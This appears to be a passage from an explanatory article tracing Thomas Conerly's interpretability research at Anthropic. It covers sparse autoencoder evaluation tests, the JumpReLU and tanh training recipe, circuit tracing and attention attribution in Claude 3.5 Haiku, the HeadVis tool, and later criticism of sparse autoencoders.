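Until May 2024, Conerly and his colleagues tuned their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly to lower the training loss. In Anthropic's August 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Jack Lindsey and Hoagy Cunningham described two tests that measure interpretability more directly. In both, a Claude model reads examples of text that activated a feature, then predicts how the feature responds to other text. Accurate predictions suggest that the feature has one consistent meaning.

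### Two tests of interpretability

The contrastive test came out of a recurring problem in how researchers look for features. They often compare two prompts that differ in one concept, but a "flower" feature might respond to a description of one kind of flower but not to another. The team listed about 100 concepts, from photosynthesis to sham elections. For each, a language model wrote two sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved the concept. When a feature was active on just one of the sentences, Claude had to pick which, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

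The team averaged the results in two ways, once counting every answer equally and once giving more weight to strong activations. Suppose Claude is right about a feature at its maximum strength and wrong about one at a tenth of its maximum. The unweighted score is 50%, but the weighted score is 1/1.1, or 91%. The weighted score is therefore lowered less by errors on weak activations, which critics had noticed were vague for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

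In the sort test, Claude sees the strongest examples for two features, plus one more piece of text, and decides which feature the text is more likely to activate. Claude should do badly if a feature's strongest examples don't represent its other examples well. It can also do badly if two features seem to mean the same thing but activate in different contexts, which the team had often seen. The team ended up relying on a version that paired features at random, so it probably rarely tested such near-duplicates.

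The three then worked with Templeton and Andrew Persic to compare six versions of the SAE, several based on outside research. The newer designs reproduced activations more accurately for a given number of active features. Some might have looked good only because their training targeted that number directly, so the team wanted a separate check. The standard SAE in the comparison had about 260,000 features and was trained on 400 million tokens from a medium-sized model.

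Anthropic's team found that the newer versions beat the standard SAE but scored too close together to rank. It suggested choosing among them on other grounds, such as ease of use and reliability at larger scale.

They had picked three scores out of many by checking which ones improved as the loss fell. This is a sensible way to discard noisy measures, but it assumes that a lower loss means better features, so these tests can't independently confirm that assumption.

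In an earlier note, Anthropic's team had reported that SAEs trained with one design, the tanh penalty, had many features that fired very often and made no sense. The comparison showed that by August 2024 tanh was no worse than the other designs in this respect. The team's best guess was that the April 2024 recipe had fixed the problem, but they didn't remove the April changes one at a time to find out which was responsible.

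### The January 2025 recipe

Conerly was first author of "Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques", written with five colleagues for Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates*. It describes how the team was training dictionaries by then, without ReLU or the old sparsity penalty.

The new encoder uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ. Encoder values above θ pass through unchanged, and lower values become zero, which turns the feature off. In the note, thresholds start at about 1.1 (a logarithm of 0.1).

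A jump like this is hard to train. A slight change in the threshold usually has no effect and occasionally switches a feature completely on or off, so there is no slope for training to follow. The team used a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope whenever a value is within 1 of the threshold. They took the technique from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who used it to adjust only the thresholds, and extended it to all the SAE's weights.

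In the notation used earlier, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ tanh(4 fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) + μ Σ ReLU(θᵢ − fᵢ)‖dᵢ‖

where Σ means a sum over all features. The middle term is the sparsity penalty. It keeps the decoder norm from April 2024 but puts the result through tanh, a curve that rises steeply from zero and flattens out at one. For a direction of length one, a feature at strength 2 costs almost exactly λ, and so does a feature at strength 20. The penalty comes close to counting the active features.

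The tanh penalty nearly eliminates shrinkage for strong features because understating their values barely lowers the penalty. Understating a value of 2 as 1.9 lowered the old penalty by 0.1λ, but it lowers the tanh penalty by less than a millionth of λ.

The tanh penalty still favours merging features, though. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the merged feature incurs about half the penalty for two separate ones, compared with about 71% before tanh.

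The last term in the formula, the "pre-act loss", is meant to prevent dead features. It penalises a feature for being below its threshold, and reducing that penalty brings the feature closer to firing. The formula uses the feature's strength after the threshold, which is zero for every inactive feature, but the name suggests that the team meant the strength before the threshold. The term's weight μ is only three millionths, because almost every feature is inactive on any given token and the small penalties add up. Conerly and his co-authors found the term extremely helpful, and it is much simpler than ghost grads.

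In Anthropic's recipe, the team also runs some data through the encoder before training and sets each feature's constant so that about 10,000 features fire on each activation, whatever the size of the dictionary. With a million features, each one fires 1% of the time, and with ten million, 0.1%. Ten thousand active features is far too many for a finished dictionary, but starting with that many lets every feature learn something before the penalty reduces the number that fire.

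The new recipe increases the sparsity penalty λ linearly from zero over the whole run, rather than only the first 5%, so feature activations become sparse gradually.

The note gives the final value of λ as "around 10" in one paragraph and 20 as "a reasonable default" in another. Conerly and his co-authors don't explain the difference. A run that ends at 20 has an average λ of 10, but this may be a coincidence. Anyone copying the recipe would do best to try both.

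The authors also admitted that they hadn't tested each choice extensively on its own. They offered the recipe as a starting point for other groups, and some researchers outside Anthropic noticed it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), for example, cites both this note and the one from April 2024.

### From features to circuits

The January recipe also works for dictionaries whose target differs from their input, such as transcoders. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder uses the input to a layer of neurons to predict the layer's output. A transcoder therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, which makes it easier to trace how features affect one another. Researchers call a group of features that interact this way a circuit.

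In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer of neurons. They replaced the neurons with these features to build a "replacement model". The largest one for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which were limited to those the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

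The replacement model agrees with the original model half the time, which isn't enough to explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the team therefore added corrections for the replacement model's errors and held the attention patterns, which control how the model moves information between tokens, at their original values. The corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original model.

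With those parts fixed, one feature's effect on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature at strength 2 with a weight of 0.5 adds 1.0 to a later feature's input, and another at strength 1 with a weight of −0.3 subtracts 0.3. With no other inputs, the later feature receives 0.7 and fires if that is above its threshold. An attribution graph shows all these effects as arrows. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the team pruned it, typically removing 90% of the features and other nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour explained.

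A graph can match the model's output perfectly and still describe steps the model doesn't take, so researchers have to test it by changing features in the original model. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a dictionary of 30 million features. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered Austin, and the graph contained an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento.

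They also found that Haiku sometimes plans rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the next line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. They warned that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

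Both papers came out on March 27, 2025, and list "Thomas Conerly" without marking him as a core contributor. The names are in roughly alphabetical order until the last five, which are Sam Zimmerman, Kelley Rivoire, Conerly, Chris Olah and Joshua Batson, the corresponding author. A closing group like this often contains managers and senior advisers, so Conerly may have had a supporting role, but the order doesn't show whether he was managing, engineering or advising.

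His work on training methods was more clearly linked to the project. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders with JumpReLU and a tanh penalty that includes the decoder norm, as in the January recipe. They found this combination modestly better than the alternatives, though they suspected other choices could do about as well.

### Explaining attention

Because the attention patterns were held fixed, a graph could show that Haiku had copied a name from earlier in the text, but not why it had attended to that name rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) addressed this large gap. Conerly is again listed third from last, this time among 11 authors, and is again not a core contributor.

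An attention head gives each earlier token a score for how relevant it is to the current one. If the current token has features with strengths aᵢ and the earlier token has features with strengths bⱼ, the score is

Σ aᵢ bⱼ mᵢⱼ

plus terms for constants and reconstruction errors. The number mᵢⱼ comes from the head's weights and measures how well it matches feature i with feature j. Researchers can sort the products by size and read off which pairs of features drew the head's attention.

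On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, for instance, the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on 1945. When the researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded because the colour and the fruit matched, while others responded when the two clashed. Haiku didn't seem to work out the right colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

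The method explains a head's scores but not how they compete, since a head may attend to a token only because the other tokens scored lower. It also still relies on SAEs, which Kamath and colleagues trained on the residual stream at every layer because the alternatives they tried led to larger errors.

### HeadVis and his present role

The latest dated evidence of Conerly's work is *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), a paper published on May 4, 2026 that introduced an interactive tool for studying attention heads. He is the last of eight authors, one of three core research contributors and the corresponding author, so he was doing interpretability research at Anthropic as of that date. The last author is often the person who supervised the project, though AI papers don't follow this convention consistently. The paper doesn't give his job title.

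HeadVis helps researchers find out what an attention head does across ordinary text, since the head's behaviour on one task can be misleading. They can browse the text on which a head is most active, see which tokens it attends to, and break its attention scores down into pairs of features. The team tried HeadVis on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One induction head matches sounds instead of exact words. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", and the feature breakdown showed that it was matching the "ee" sound. Another head, which earlier research had linked to measuring the width of a line of text, does at least two other jobs, joining the parts of long words and the parts of years, such as 1 and 776 in 1776. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they hadn't spotted in the examples or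 the feature breakdown.

The team was less sure about a head that helps Haiku choose answers to multiple-choice questions. More generally, it seems to find relevant content to repeat. Their best guess was that this is a single behaviour, but they had looked at only a handful of examples and couldn't describe it precisely enough to test.

The last head picks out places that don't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each claim five cities are in one country, although one of them is foreign. From the country's name, the head attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. They traced this to the head's weights. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head's weights transform them, the average cosine is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for foreign ones.

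The head was much harder to follow in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a", apparently because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that word. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median attention was 0.27 with the names of 51 other African countries, so the explanation fits the direction of the effect better than its size. Luger and colleagues thought they had found only part of what this head does.

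They also distinguished heads from neurons. A neuron writes to the model in a single direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart, which requires superposition. A head can write in many directions, so it can do unrelated jobs without superposition. No method yet splits attention layers into simple parts as well as transcoders split layers of neurons, and the team released the HeadVis interface partly so that others could look for good test cases.

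### How researchers now regard sparse autoencoders

SAEs have lost some of their standing since 2024, but researchers still use them. Google DeepMind reported negative results in 2025, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites two other criticisms from that year. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, which makes it harder to treat any one dictionary as the model's true set of concepts. Kenny Peng and colleagues recommended SAEs for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper that concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

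A newer finding challenges the reason for using SAEs at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. If that holds widely, researchers could trace some circuits without training an SAE.

Anthropic has kept working on SAEs. In May 2026, its team reported on how to predict which features will change a model's behaviour, and in June, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme called SAEs "a valuable tool" and presented a new variety that averages over a whole turn of conversation. Outside the company, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addressed the problem of unstable features in November. Peng and colleagues' advice fits the evidence fairly well, because in the circuit papers researchers mostly used SAEs and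 related methods to come up with explanations, which they then had to test on the model itself.
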